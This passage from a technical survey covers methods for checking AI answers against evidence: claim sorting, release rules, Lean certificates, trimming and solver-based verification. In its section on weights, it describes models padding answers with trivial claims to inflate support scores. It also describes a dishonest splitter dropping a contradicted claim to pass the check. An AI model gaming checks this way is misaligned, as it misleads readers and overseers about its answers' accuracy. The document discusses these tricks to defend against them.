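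Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for long research reports written by AI systems, sort claims by whether they need outside evidence and where that evidence is:

| Type | Description | Checked? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The sentence has its own citation | Yes |
| B | The claim relies on a citation elsewhere in the same section | Yes |
| C | The claim relies on a citation in an earlier section | Yes |
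| D | The claim restates the report's own content | No |
| E | The claim is common knowledge or the author's own result | No |
| F | The claim needs outside evidence but has no source | No |

In the reports studied, only 62.5% of the claims in types A to C had their own citation. The system could check about 91% of them by tracing the uncited claims back to earlier citations. Sorting claims first therefore lets the system check many claims it would miss if it looked only at cited sentences, and avoids spending money on sentences such as "In conclusion, this report reviewed solar technology".

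Leaving some claim types unchecked means that the system can miss contradictions. An unsourced claim that solar panels last 50 years without degrading is type F, so it never reaches the verifier. It lowers the report's separate coverage score but not its factuality score, which covers only types A to C. A conclusion that reverses the report's own finding is type D and also goes unchecked. A contradiction checker should run a new search for type F claims and compare type D claims with the body of the report.

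The sorting is also unreliable. The version that Han and colleagues chose had an F1 of about 0.68 for assigning claims to the six types and 0.79 for deciding whether a claim needed checking, measured against expert labels for 728 claims from two reports. Their verifier has only two verdicts for documents it can read, "supported" and "not supported", so even the test claims that they altered to contradict the sources count only as "not supported".

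A claim of any origin can have any status. A claim with a citation may contradict the page it cites, and a model's guess may turn out to have good support. PAGR's labels partly mix origin and status, because a guess becomes a base claim once an accepted source is found for it, and the label no longer shows that it began as a guess. Jiao and colleagues avoid this by storing the data's history separately from the claim's support. They also record how the sources relate to the claim, such as whether either source is enough alone, the claim needs both, or the two conflict.

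### Choosing a scheme

| Task | Suitable scheme |
|---|---|
| Checking an answer against several documents that may disagree | Koomullil's four statuses, with passages scored separately as well as together |
| Measuring a model's accuracy against one reference work | Saeed and Razniewski's three labels |
| Checking claims against a database or knowledge graph | Li and Song's statuses, plus one for conflicting evidence |
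| Deciding which facts a database may treat as established | Wang and Wu's base, derived and hypothesis |
| Checking claims based on sensors or other measurements | Jiao and colleagues' test of admissibility, followed by a check of support |
| Deciding which sentences of a long report to check, and against which source | Han and colleagues' six types, followed by one of the schemes that separate contradiction from missing support |

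A checker that needs both a claim's origin and its status should store them in separate fields. For the claim about dogs, the origin field would record that the claim came from the model's answer, with a citation to the museum's website. The status field would contain "contested", next to the scores of 0.82 and 0.55, the thresholds of 0.70 and 0.50, and the two passages. If the museum later bans dogs and updates its website, the checker can replace the old passage and recompute the status without losing the record of where the claim came from.

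## Deciding whether to release an answer, and what is proved about the rule

Once every claim has a label, the checker must decide whether to release the answer. A simple rule releases an answer if the evidence supports enough of it. Koomullil adds a limit on how much of the answer the evidence may dispute, and gives a computer-checked proof that no answer released under the rule exceeds the limit. The proof is very short and is about the claims' labels, which may be wrong.

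### The four shares and the release rule

Each claim has a positive weight that reflects its importance. An answer's supported share is the total weight of its supported claims divided by the total weight of all its claims. The contradicted, contested and unknown shares work the same way, so the four shares add up to 1. Koomullil's rule releases an answer only if it meets both of these conditions:

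supported share ≥ minimum support

contradicted share + contested share ≤ refutation limit

The made-up clinical answer from the previous section has five claims:

| Claim | Weight | Support score | Refutation score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's diagnosis | 3 | 0.92 | 0.03 | Supported |
| The recommended drug | 2 | 0.88 | 0.04 | Supported |
| How often to take it | 1 | 0.81 | 0.02 | Supported |
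| The allergy check found the patient safe | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.71 | Contradicted |
| The follow-up schedule | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Unknown |

The weights add up to 8, of which 6 (75%) is supported, 1.5 (18.75%) is contradicted, and 0.5 (6.25%) is unknown. A rule whose only requirement was 70% support would release this answer, including a drug recommendation and an assurance about allergies that the evidence contradicts. Adding a 5% refutation limit, which Koomullil used in an experiment on the HotpotQA question set, blocks the answer.

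The limit has no effect when the minimum support is very high. If the evidence must support 95% of an answer, at most 5% is left for everything else. The limit matters at lower minimums, which a builder may need because verifiers reject many sound claims. Neither condition treats unknown claims separately, so with a minimum support of 70%, up to 30% of a released answer can be unknown.

Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models, can block any response whose grounding score is below a minimum set by the builder, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversation and reasoning. The check has no separate limit on contradictions. It treats "The capital of Japan is London" as ungrounded when the source gives Tokyo, but it treats any new information that the source doesn't mention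 the same way. The service evaluates all the sources together, which can hide disagreement between them.

AWS also warns that if an application shows text as the model writes it, the user can see an entire irrelevant response before the service flags it. To avoid the same problem, a system that uses Koomullil's rule has to hold back the text until the model finishes the answer, because it can't calculate the shares before then.

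### How weights and padding change the result

With equal weights, the clinical answer would have 60% support, and even the support-only rule would block it. The choice of weights can therefore decide the outcome, but Koomullil gives no method for setting them. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes metrics sensitive to errors in important claims, but a builder still has to decide what counts as important.

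A model can also dilute a contradiction by adding obvious statements. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect support score. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could easily score over 80%. The same padding works against a refutation limit. If one of ten equally weighted claims is contradicted, the contradicted share is 10%, and a 5% limit blocks the answer. Adding ten trivial, supported claims reduces the share to exactly 5%, and the answer passes.

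Jiang and colleagues counter this by giving each claim a weight of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability of the claim given only obvious facts, such as that the subject is a person. A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of about 3. When one claim entails another, their program keeps only one of them, so a paraphrase doesn't count twice. These weights make padding almost useless, but they measure how surprising a claim is, not how much harm it could do. A routine statement that a patient has no allergies might have a low weight even if it could do serious harm.

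Another option is to release claims one at a time instead of using shares. In their experiments with sensor data, Jiao and colleagues release only certified claims that also pass the required source checks. Support from an auxiliary source can't make up for weak direct support, and strong support for one claim can't make up for a problem with another.

### What the certificate contains

Koomullil's system records each decision in a certificate written in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. Lean's core program, called the kernel, accepts the certificate only if every proof in it is valid.

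| Part of the certificate | What Lean checks |
|---|---|
| The answer, its claims and their weights | The total weight is positive, and the claims together reconstruct the answer |
| The passages, with three scores for each claim and passage | Each set of three scores adds up to 1 |
| Each claim's support score and refutation score | Each is the highest value found in any passage |
| The score thresholds and the statuses | Each status follows from the scores and thresholds |
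| The four shares | Each share matches the weights and statuses |
| The minimum support, the refutation limit and the decision | The decision is "release" exactly when both conditions hold |
| Two assumptions, that the split is faithful and the scores are right | Nothing, but Lean can list the assumptions |

The check on the shares prevents a system from recording a contradicted share of 0 when its own list includes contradicted claims.

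An auditor can check a certificate without access to the language model. The auditor runs the Lean kernel and then lists every assumption behind the proofs. The second step is necessary because Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets a programmer leave any proof unfinished. The auditor rejects a certificate that relies on "sorry" or on an undeclared assumption. Finally, the auditor confirms that the certificate's answer is the one the system gave.

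Koomullil reports that the kernel typically takes less than a tenth of a second. Producing the certificate takes far more computation, since a verifier has to score the claims against the passages. Koomullil estimates, as a rough upper bound, that the most demanding setups would need 5 to 20 times as much computation as generating the answer alone, but has not measured this.

### The reconstruction check

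A faulty or dishonest splitter can hide a contradiction by leaving out the contradicted claim. If it omits the allergy claim, the clinical answer has a total weight of 6.5. Its supported share rises to 92%, its contradicted share falls to 0, and the answer passes even with a refutation limit of 0.

To prevent this, the certificate must show that the claims together make up the original answer. A program joins the claims, converts both the result and the answer to a standard form, and tests whether the two are identical. If they differ, the system rejects the split.

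Standard forms are easy to compare but hard to produce from ordinary prose. Claimify, for example, leaves out opinions and replaces words such as "they" with names, so even a good set of claims won't match the answer word for word. A looser conversion can allow for these changes, but it may also hide a missing claim. A program that converted every text to a blank page would approve any split. Passing the check therefore proves only that the split kept the information the conversion preserves. Koomullil lists a faithful split among the certificate's assumptions and acknowledges that the check reduces the risk of an omission but doesn't eliminate it.

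### The lemma and its proof

Koomullil's central result about the rule is a lemma:

> If a certificate's decision is "release", the contradicted share plus the contested share is at most the refutation limit.

A valid certificate contains a proof that the decision is "release" exactly when both conditions of the rule hold. So if the decision is "release", both conditions hold, and the second condition is the statement of the lemma. Lean has checked this proof of the lemma.

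With a refutation limit of 0, the contradicted and contested shares must both be 0. No claim with a positive weight can then have either status, because a sum of positive weights can't be 0. This fails if weights can be negative, since a contested claim with a weight of −1.5 would cancel a contradicted claim with a weight of 1.5. Koomullil defines all weights as positive, but the simplified certificate printed in the paper checks only their total, so an auditor should also check each weight.

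With a limit above 0, some contradicted claims can pass. If an answer has 30 equally weighted claims, each makes up 3.3% of it, so a 5% limit allows one contradicted claim but not two. The certificate records that claim as contradicted, but the reader normally sees only the answer. The Lean lemma is named "no_silent_contradictions", which is accurate only for someone who reads the certificate. To prevent unflagged contradictions, the application also has to display a warning next to the claim.

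A builder might still choose a limit above 0 because of false alarms. Suppose the verifier wrongly marks 1% of sound claims as contradicted, with independent errors. A limit of 0 would then block 26% of sound answers with 30 claims (1 − 0.99³⁰). A limit of 5% would block only 3.6% of them, because blocking would require at least two false alarms. However, it would also let a single real contradiction through.

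### What the lemma assumes

The inequality in the lemma holds no matter how inaccurate the verifier is, because it only compares recorded shares with a limit. To conclude anything about the evidence, we must also assume that the splitter captured the whole answer and that the verifier scored every claim correctly. Even then, the conclusion covers only the passages that the search returned.

The clinical example shows how little the lemma guarantees without those assumptions. The allergy claim has a refutation score of 0.71. If the builder raises the threshold for refutation from 0.50 to 0.75, the claim becomes unknown and the contradicted share falls to 0. The answer then passes a rule with 70% minimum support and a refutation limit of 0, although the evidence hasn't changed. The new certificate is as valid as the old one, but it records the threshold, so an auditor could question the choice.

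Verifier errors have the same effect. Suppose a verifier misses 5% of contradictions, its errors are independent, and the refutation limit is 0. If three otherwise acceptable answers contain one contradiction each, the checker has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of releasing at least one of them, and any answer it releases will have a valid certificate.

If all three contradictions are in one answer, the checker releases it only if the verifier misses all of them. If the verifier has a 5% chance of missing each one and its errors are independent, the chance of missing all three is about 1 in 8,000 (0.05³). But errors are often related. For example, a verifier that ignores dates could miss three wrong dates for the same reason, and the chance could then be as high as 5%.

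Koomullil recommends testing the verifier every month on expert-labelled examples, and again whenever the builder changes the verifier or the document collection. The system should also confirm that each new case falls within the range of subjects and passage lengths those tests covered.

### Trimming an answer instead of blocking it

Blocking an answer because of one bad claim also discards the good ones. Koomullil therefore proposes a trimming operator, the "maximal certifiable residue". It considers every set of claims that satisfies a list of constraints and keeps the set with the greatest total weight. A fixed ordering breaks ties. If no claims can be kept, the system gives no answer.

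One constraint might require the evidence to support every claim the system keeps. Others could forbid claims that contradict each other, exclude banned content, or require a safety check before the system recommends an action.

Koomullil's theorem about the operator makes two assumptions about every constraint. An empty set of claims must satisfy it, and removing claims from a set that satisfies it must never cause a violation. The theorem then states:

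- **A heaviest set exists.** At least the empty set qualifies, and there are only finitely many sets to compare.
- **No qualifying set is heavier than the one kept.** This follows from how the operator chooses.
- **Trimming again changes nothing.** The kept set already satisfies the constraints, so there is no reason to remove more.
- **Adding a constraint can't increase the weight kept.** A new constraint can only rule out sets.
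- **Adding evidence can't increase the weight kept, if new evidence only adds or tightens constraints.** This follows from the previous point.

The condition in the last point often fails in practice. The follow-up schedule in the clinical example is unknown because no passage supports it strongly enough. If a new search finds a supporting passage, the operator can keep the schedule, and the weight goes up.

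### Testing the operator on the clinical example

In the clinical example, Koomullil requires the evidence to support every kept claim and makes the drug recommendation depend on the allergy check. The first constraint removes the allergy claim and the follow-up schedule. The second removes the drug, because the allergy check failed. Other rules give different results:

| Rule | Claims the reader sees | Weight kept |
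|---|---|---|
| At least 70% support | All five | 8 |
| At least 70% support and a 5% refutation limit | None | 0 |
| Remove contradicted claims only | Diagnosis, drug, frequency, follow-up | 6.5 |
| Koomullil's trimming | Diagnosis, frequency | 4 |
| The same, but the frequency also requires the drug | Diagnosis | 3 |

Koomullil's result removes the drug but keeps how often to take it, so the reader might apply the instruction to a different drug. Adding a rule that the frequency can appear only with the drug fixes this.

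Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, studied the same problem in solutions to math questions. One solution gave two expressions for the slope of a line and then set them equal. An earlier method that judged each step separately removed the second expression but kept the step beginning "Setting these equal". Rubin-Toles and colleagues instead had GPT-4o record which steps depend on which, and removed any step that depended on a removed one. With a cut-off chosen by a statistical method, about 90% of the trimmed solutions had no errors or missing steps, and they kept almost 80% of the original steps.

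An error-free trimmed solution can still lack the final answer. At that 90% setting, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained the correct one. But trimmed solutions can also help the model make a new attempt. Before trimming, 28% of the answers were wrong. That fell to 10% when the model filled in the gaps in solutions trimmed at the strictest setting, but only to 26% when it started from solutions whose steps had been judged separately.

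The researchers also tried to map dependencies in biographies, but the results were nonsensical and sometimes circular, because the facts in a biography don't usually build on one another. Medical advice probably needs such a map more than a biography does, since a reader can't interpret a dose without knowing the drug.

### When one claim needs another

Dependencies can violate the theorem's assumption that removing claims is always safe. It depends on how the builder writes the rule:

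- **Keep the drug only if the allergy claim has the status "supported".** The status stays the same when the operator removes claims, so the assumption holds.
- **Keep the drug only if the answer also keeps the allergy claim.** A set with both claims satisfies this rule, but removing the allergy claim breaks it, so the assumption fails.

Koomullil describes the clinical example both ways. The difference matters because a certificate for a trimmed answer must include a proof that every constraint meets the assumption. No such proof exists under the second version of the rule, so the system can't produce a valid certificate.

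The first version isn't enough for the dose frequency. The drug claim has the status "supported", so a rule based only on that status would keep the frequency even after the operator removed the drug. A program can solve this by first marking every claim that fails on its own, then every claim that depends on a marked one. The remaining constraint is to keep no marked claims, which meets the assumption. This works if the other constraints apply to one claim at a time. If two claims contradict each other and only one can stay, the choice determines which other claims lose their basis, so the program has to evaluate them together.

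Most of the theorem's conclusions hold even when the assumption fails. As long as the empty set qualifies and the weights are positive, a heaviest set still exists, and trimming it again changes nothing. But some parts of the trimmed answer may not satisfy the constraints, which could cause trouble if an app shows only the first few lines.

### Other costs of trimming

Trimming an answer protects readers less than blocking it. In the earlier example, the answer has three contradictions and the verifier misses 5% of contradictions. Blocking the whole answer fails only if the verifier misses all three, a chance of about 1 in 8,000. Trimming removes only the contradictions the verifier detects, so the chance that at least one reaches the reader is 14%. A system could guard against this by sending the rest of the answer to a second verifier whenever the first finds a contradiction.

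Removing a claim can also hide useful information. In the clinical example, the evidence contradicts the claim that the allergy check found the patient safe. The trimmed answer doesn't mention allergies, although a doctor would want to know about the conflict. Koomullil's system logs the removed claims, but the reader needs to see the important ones too.

The remaining claims may also need rewriting to form a readable answer. In a twelve-claim version of the apixaban example, with 92% support and 8% contradiction, the system removes the false claim that the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range. Koomullil's sample output then warns that the standard dose is outside the label for this patient and recommends a lower dose or another drug. This warning reverses the removed claim, so deletion alone can't have produced it. If a model writes new sentences after trimming, the checker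 has to split them into claims and verify those too.

Finding the heaviest set can take a lot of computation. Five claims form 32 possible sets, but 30 claims form more than a billion. If every constraint applies to a single claim, a program can just remove the claims that fail. If some pairs of claims can't appear together, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Koomullil expects standard solvers to handle up to about 100 claims, but gives no timings.

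Proving that the chosen set is the heaviest is also difficult, because comparing it with every other set could again take a billion steps. Szeider (2026), in *PBLEAN*, describes a possible way around this. Some solvers can output a proof of their result, and PBLean imports such proofs into Lean. It handles problems in which each variable is 0 or 1 and the constraints are linear inequalities. The clinical example fits this form. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>5</sub> be 1 for each claim that the system keeps and 0 for each that it removes, in the order of the first table:

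maximise 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> + 1.5*x*<sub>4</sub> + 0.5*x*<sub>5</sub>

subject to *x*<sub>4</sub> = 0, *x*<sub>5</sub> = 0, *x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>4</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>2</sub>

The last two inequalities express the dependencies. They force *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> to be 0, so the maximum is 3, which comes from the diagnosis alone. Szeider reports that the method works for proofs with tens of thousands of steps.

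A builder could also skip this proof. Safety depends on the kept claims satisfying the constraints, which is quick to check. If the set isn't the heaviest possible, the answer only omits some information it could have included.

### The proposed "certified" verdict

Koomullil also proposes a summary record for each answer, called the Universal Assurance Card, which gives one of four verdicts. "Certified" means that every required check passed, "partial" means that some checks are missing, "residue" means that the system trimmed the answer, and "abstain" means that it gave no answer.

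A built-in test checks whether the verdict is consistent with the rest of the card. For a "certified" verdict, the contradicted share must be 0, no part of the process may be unverified, and the question must be within the system's scope. The answer must also pass the checks for forbidden content and unsafe actions.

The test does not use the contested, supported or unknown shares. Suppose an answer consists only of the contested claim that the Aldwick Maritime Museum opens on Sundays. The contradicted share is 0 and the contested share is 100%, so the card can pass as "certified", but the release rule would block the same answer under any refutation limit below 100%.

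Koomullil left these checks out on purpose, so that each application could set its own policy. But a person who sees "certified" may not know that the policy matters. Also requiring the contested share to be 0 would remove the conflict with the release rule.

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes a system that gives a verdict for or against a statement only if it has an adequate certificate for exactly one side. If it has certificates for both, it withholds the verdict and records the reason as "U-CONFLICT". If it runs out of time or computing resources first, it records "U-COMPUTE", and a certificate may still exist.

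The card is also less developed than the release rule. Koomullil distinguishes "compiled" parts, which Lean has checked, from "specified" parts, which are written down but not yet built into the program. The lemma and the main results about trimming are compiled, but the card and its consistency test are only specified. The paper leaves blank the body of the function that would apply an application's policy.

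The card for the apixaban case gives the verdict "residue", but its shares of 92% supported and 8% contradicted describe the answer before trimming. A program that compared these shares with a 1% limit on contradictions would reject the trimmed answer because of a claim that is no longer in it. The card should list the shares before and after trimming separately.

### Limits for different uses

Koomullil suggests limits for five kinds of application. Unlike the release rule, these limits apply separately to contradicted and contested claims. The last column shows how many equally weighted claims an answer must have for one contradicted claim to be within the limit.

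| Use | Minimum support | Most contradicted | Most contested | Claims needed for one contradiction to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Answering questions within a company | 70% | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Legal research | 90% | 2% | 8% | 50 |
| Clinical advice | 95% | 1% | 4% | 100 |
| Agents that take actions | 95% | 0% | 2% | Never |

For most answers, the legal and clinical limits effectively ban contradictions. In an answer with 30 equally weighted claims, one contradiction makes up 3.3% of the total weight, which exceeds both limits. A contradiction can pass in a shorter answer only if its weight is low, so the choice of weights matters most in these fields.

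The company limits are much looser. They would block the five-claim clinical answer, which has enough support at 75% but too much contradiction at 18.75%. But they would allow an answer with the same shares as the apixaban case, 92% support and 8% contradiction. An internal assistant at a hospital therefore needs the clinical limits, even if it seems like an ordinary company tool.

For company, legal and clinical use, the limits on contradicted and contested claims add up to exactly the share of claims that need not be supported. In legal research, for example, at least 90% of claims must be supported, at most 2% can be contradicted and at most 8% can be contested. A single combined limit of 10% would therefore add nothing to the support requirement. The separate limit on contradictions is needed because without it the whole 10% could be contradicted.

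The policies also limit the record's age to 30 days for company questions, 7 days for legal research, 24 hours for clinical advice and one hour for agents. Koomullil offers all these figures as starting points, to be adjusted using each application's own data.

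## Proving support or contradiction by translating claims into logic

Koomullil's lemma about the release rule takes the verifier's scores as given. For some claims, a program can do without scores. A language model translates the evidence and the claim into formulas. A solver, which is a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, then works out how they relate. It runs two tests, one with the claim and one with the claim's negation:

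| Evidence with the claim | Evidence with its negation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can all be true | Can't all be true | Supported |
| Can't all be true | Can all be true | Contradicted |
| Can all be true | Can all be true | Unknown |
| Can't all be true | Can't all be true | The evidence conflicts with itself |

The last result looks like "contested", but the conflict within the evidence may have nothing to do with the claim, so the checker should first test whether the evidence alone is consistent.

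### A claim about inflation, step by step

Kekatos and colleagues suggest using a solver for claims such as "Inflation fell by more than three points between the first and third quarters". Suppose an invented statistics office reports annual inflation of 6.2% in the first quarter, 4.9% in the second and 3.4% in the third. If *d* is the size of the fall, the translation has five statements:

| Label | Statement | Where it comes from |
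|---|---|---|
| A | *q*<sub>1</sub> = 6.2 | Published figure |
| B | *q*<sub>2</sub> = 4.9 | Published figure |
| C | *q*<sub>3</sub> = 3.4 | Published figure |
| D | *d* = *q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>3</sub> | The meaning of "fell by" |
| E | *d* > 3 | The claim |

A, C and D force *d* to be 2.8, which conflicts with E. No values satisfy all five statements, so the evidence contradicts the claim. The solver can also return an unsatisfiable core, a set of statements that can't all hold. Here it is A, C, D and E. This core is minimal, because if we remove any one statement, the other three can all hold. Solvers don't always return a minimal core, but a program can shrink one by removing statements and testing whether the rest still conflict.

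The core shows that the second quarter doesn't matter, but it doesn't show which statement is wrong. A misprint in the first-quarter figure would produce the same core as a false claim.

If the claim were that inflation fell by more than two points, E would be *d* > 2. If E were then replaced with its negation, *d* ≤ 2, the solver would find no solution, so the claim would follow from the evidence. A claim about the fourth quarter would be unknown, because the series has no figure for that quarter.

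The formulas can also allow for rounding. If the published figures are correct to one decimal place, *q*<sub>1</sub> is between 6.15 and 6.25 and *q*<sub>3</sub> is between 3.35 and 3.45, so the fall is between 2.7 and 2.9 points. The original claim is still false, but a claim that inflation fell by more than 2.8 points is now unknown.

A solver can also search for a reading that makes the claim true. Suppose the monthly rate was 6.6% in January, the highest in the first quarter, and 3.1% in September, the lowest in the third. If "between the first and third quarters" can mean from any month in one to any month in the other, the solver will find a fall of 3.5 points and can prove that no choice of months gives a fall of four points.

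### What different formal methods provide

Kekatos and colleagues group formal methods by what they give an auditor or reader. They use "certificate" more narrowly than Koomullil does, only for guarantees about a stated set of changes to an input.

| Result | Example | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A derivation from official records that someone held an office in 2019 | The formulas match the claim that a person wrote | A wrong translation makes it a proof of some other claim |
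| Counterexample or conflicting set | Two of five incident reports whose casualty counts can't both be right | The formulas include everything that matters | The conflict is in the formulas but not in the evidence |
| Certificate | A guarantee that no small edit to a claim changes a detector's label | An opponent would use only edits of that kind | The opponent puts a genuine photo in a false context instead |
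| Probability bound | A limit on the chance that a story gets more than a set number of reshares | The model's probabilities match measured behaviour | The probabilities are wrong, or a simulation silently replaces a calculation that is too slow |
| Runtime verdict | A log entry showing that a flagged item waited over 30 minutes for review | The log records the relevant events | The log leaves out the failure |

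Only proofs and conflicting sets directly address whether the evidence supports a claim. The other results mostly concern the checking software or how claims spread.

Of the 121 works in the survey, 30 apply such methods directly to fact-checking or related problems, and 57 describe methods from other fields that might transfer. Standard fact-checking benchmarks contain no reference proofs, so a system that derives the correct verdict gets the same score as one that guesses it.

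### ProoFVer and natural logic

Translation can lose part of a sentence's meaning, so some systems reason over the words themselves. This approach, natural logic, turns the evidence into the claim one phrase at a time and labels how each replacement affects the truth. Take the museum notice "Children under twelve enter free", read as covering all such children:

| Replacement | Relation | Verdict |
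|---|---|---|
| "Children under twelve" becomes "nine-year-olds" | Narrower group | Supported |
| "Children under twelve" becomes "children" | Wider group | Not enough information |
| "Free" becomes "for £5" | The two exclude each other | Contradicted |

The effect of a replacement depends on its position. Narrowing the group of children is safe, but narrowing "enter free" to "enter free and receive a guidebook" adds something that isn't in the notice.

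When a claim needs several replacements, fixed rules combine their labels. "Nine-year-olds enter for £5" narrows the group and then changes the price, so the notice contradicts it. The order of the replacements can affect the verdict. The notice also contradicts "All children enter for £5", but a program that widens the group first reaches "not enough information", and changing the price afterwards can't alter that. The program reaches the right verdict if it changes the price first.

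ProoFVer is a fact-checking system that uses a language model to write the labelled replacements and derives its verdict from them alone. Its explanation therefore always matches the basis for the verdict, although the model can still choose a wrong label. Kekatos and colleagues report that it beat the next best model by 13.2 points on counterfactual examples, in which a fact has changed. Natural logic is less suited to the inflation claim, which requires a subtraction. For claims that involve counts, totals or comparisons, the survey recommends running a calculation.

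### VeriFin: checking financial answers

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses a solver to check answers about US company accounts. Companies file their figures in XBRL, a format that labels each number with what it measures, its period and its unit.

A language model first proposes which figures and formula a question needs. VeriFin then looks for each figure in the filed data. The formula must come from the question, the sums the company declares in its filing, a list of standard definitions or the filing's text. The answer being tested doesn't influence the choice of figures or formula. If VeriFin can't establish a figure or the formula, it abstains.

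For example, one question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. The filing gives $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs, which add up to $62,151 million. The solver, Z3, receives these constraints:

*x*<sub>1</sub> = 34,550, *x*<sub>2</sub> = 27,601, *v* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, |*v* − answer| ≤ 0.5

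The 0.5 allows for rounding to the nearest million. If a model gave the previous year's total of $57,467 million, no value of *v* would satisfy all the constraints and VeriFin would reject the answer.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on XBRLFiling, a set of 600 questions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers, 92 were wrong. VeriFin accepted none of them, while the four baselines accepted between 6 and all 92. VeriFin also rejected 46 correct answers and abstained on seven. Kekatos and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a test on 600 incorrect claims.

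VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers from Qwen3-30B and no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. VeriFin's advantage almost disappeared with answers from GPT-5.5. Only three of those were wrong, and the judge accepted one of them.

The test conditions favoured VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling from the sums that companies declare, which VeriFin also takes formulas from. VeriFin abstained on 20 of GPT-5.5's answers to 67 questions from another benchmark, FinanceBench. Accepting no wrong answers is also weak evidence of precision when a system accepts few answers. VeriFin accepted only ten of Qwen2.5-7B's FinanceBench answers, and although all ten were correct, the 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from 69% to 100%.

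*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach on the same XBRLFiling and FinanceBench answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. Its system accepted one of 96 wrong numerical answers on XBRLFiling and four of 22 on FinanceBench. One answer gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million, but the company's own formula gives $13,750 million. The unsatisfiable core contained all seven constraints, so it didn't isolate the mistake. The size of the gap revealed the mistake, because $4,804 million equals the value of the inventory that the answer had left out.

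When every input has a fixed value, as in these examples, ordinary arithmetic would find the same conflict. Choosing the right inputs and formula is harder. Guan and colleagues had a language model classify 190 wrong answers from financial agents. The model attributed 76% to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only two answers to arithmetic or accounting errors, though no person checked the labels. On these agents' longer answers, FinVerify accepted 21 of the 190 wrong ones and rejected 65 of 167 correct ones.

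### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a solver-based tool that checks responses against rules such as refund policies and employee benefits. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. But according to AWS's technical documentation, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the translation into logic may contain errors, and the mathematical guarantee applies only if the translation is right.

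The customer first uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and rules. When a chatbot answers a question, several models translate the exchange into premises, such as "the customer is a senior", and claims, such as "the customer can't enter". The solver then compares them with the rules:

| Finding | Meaning | Nearest status |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises | Supported |
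| Invalid | The rules and premises rule the claim out | Contradicted |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Unknown |
| Impossible | The premises conflict with the rules, or the rules conflict with each other | None |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the models agree on a translation | None |

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, illustrate the system with an invented park. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot says no. The normal senior discount brings the price to $35.75 with tax. But buying $15 of park credit for $9 lowers the total to just under $35.34, even though using credit reduces the discount. Two Claude models wrongly judged the chatbot's answer valid.

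The solver found both scenarios and returned "Satisfiable". That is better than approving the answer, but most people would call the answer wrong, because the visitor asked whether there was any way to get in, and there is. The translation treats buying credit as an unknown fact, so the solver reports uncertainty even though the policy settles the question.

Amazon's headline figure of over 99% "soundness" also needs careful interpretation, because a system that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues checked 563 examples three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The system wrongly approved ten, which gives a soundness of 99.4% (1 − 10/1,689). But it approved only 179 in total, so about one approval in 18 was wrong, and it approved just 15% of the valid answers. The test counted every finding other than "Valid" as a rejection, so it doesn't show how well the system separates contradictions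 from missing support.

A "Valid" finding covers only the parts of the text that the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether a note is fake, the system may find this valid. It should list the fake note as untranslated, so an application needs to check that list as well as the finding. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the system doesn't block answers itself, so the application also needs a rule for deciding which answers to release.

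### Testing whether an answer stays within the evidence

Karpowicz's test for a grounded answer applies the same idea to all of its claims at once. The closure of the evidence is everything that the evidence implies under the permitted rules. An answer passes if every claim in it belongs to the closure:

claims in the answer ⊆ closure of the evidence

Wang and Wu show how to compute a closure for a finite database. The program starts with the source facts, adds every fact that one application of a rule can produce, and repeats until nothing new appears. Suppose the source facts are that a bell is in the gallery, the gallery is in the museum and the museum is in Aldwick. The rule is that if one thing is inside a second, and the second is inside a third, then the first is inside the third. The first round adds that the bell is in the museum and the gallery is in Aldwick, and the second adds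 that the bell is in Aldwick. The process always stops because a finite database allows only finitely many facts.

The test rejects any claim that goes beyond the evidence, but a false claim can still pass if a source is wrong, and an answer can pass even if it leaves out an important warning. If the sources contradict each other, every answer passes under classical logic. The test also rejects contradicted and unsupported claims without distinguishing between them. To tell them apart, the checker must also test whether the closure contains each claim's negation.

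The impossibility in the title of Karpowicz's paper is a different result, about conflicts between goals such as truthful reporting and giving the best possible answer when parts of a model compete over the same fact. It doesn't prove that every answer must contain an error or rule out an outside check. But Karpowicz argues that no signal inside a model can guarantee truth in every case, so somebody has to choose the evidence from outside the model.

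### When the translation is wrong

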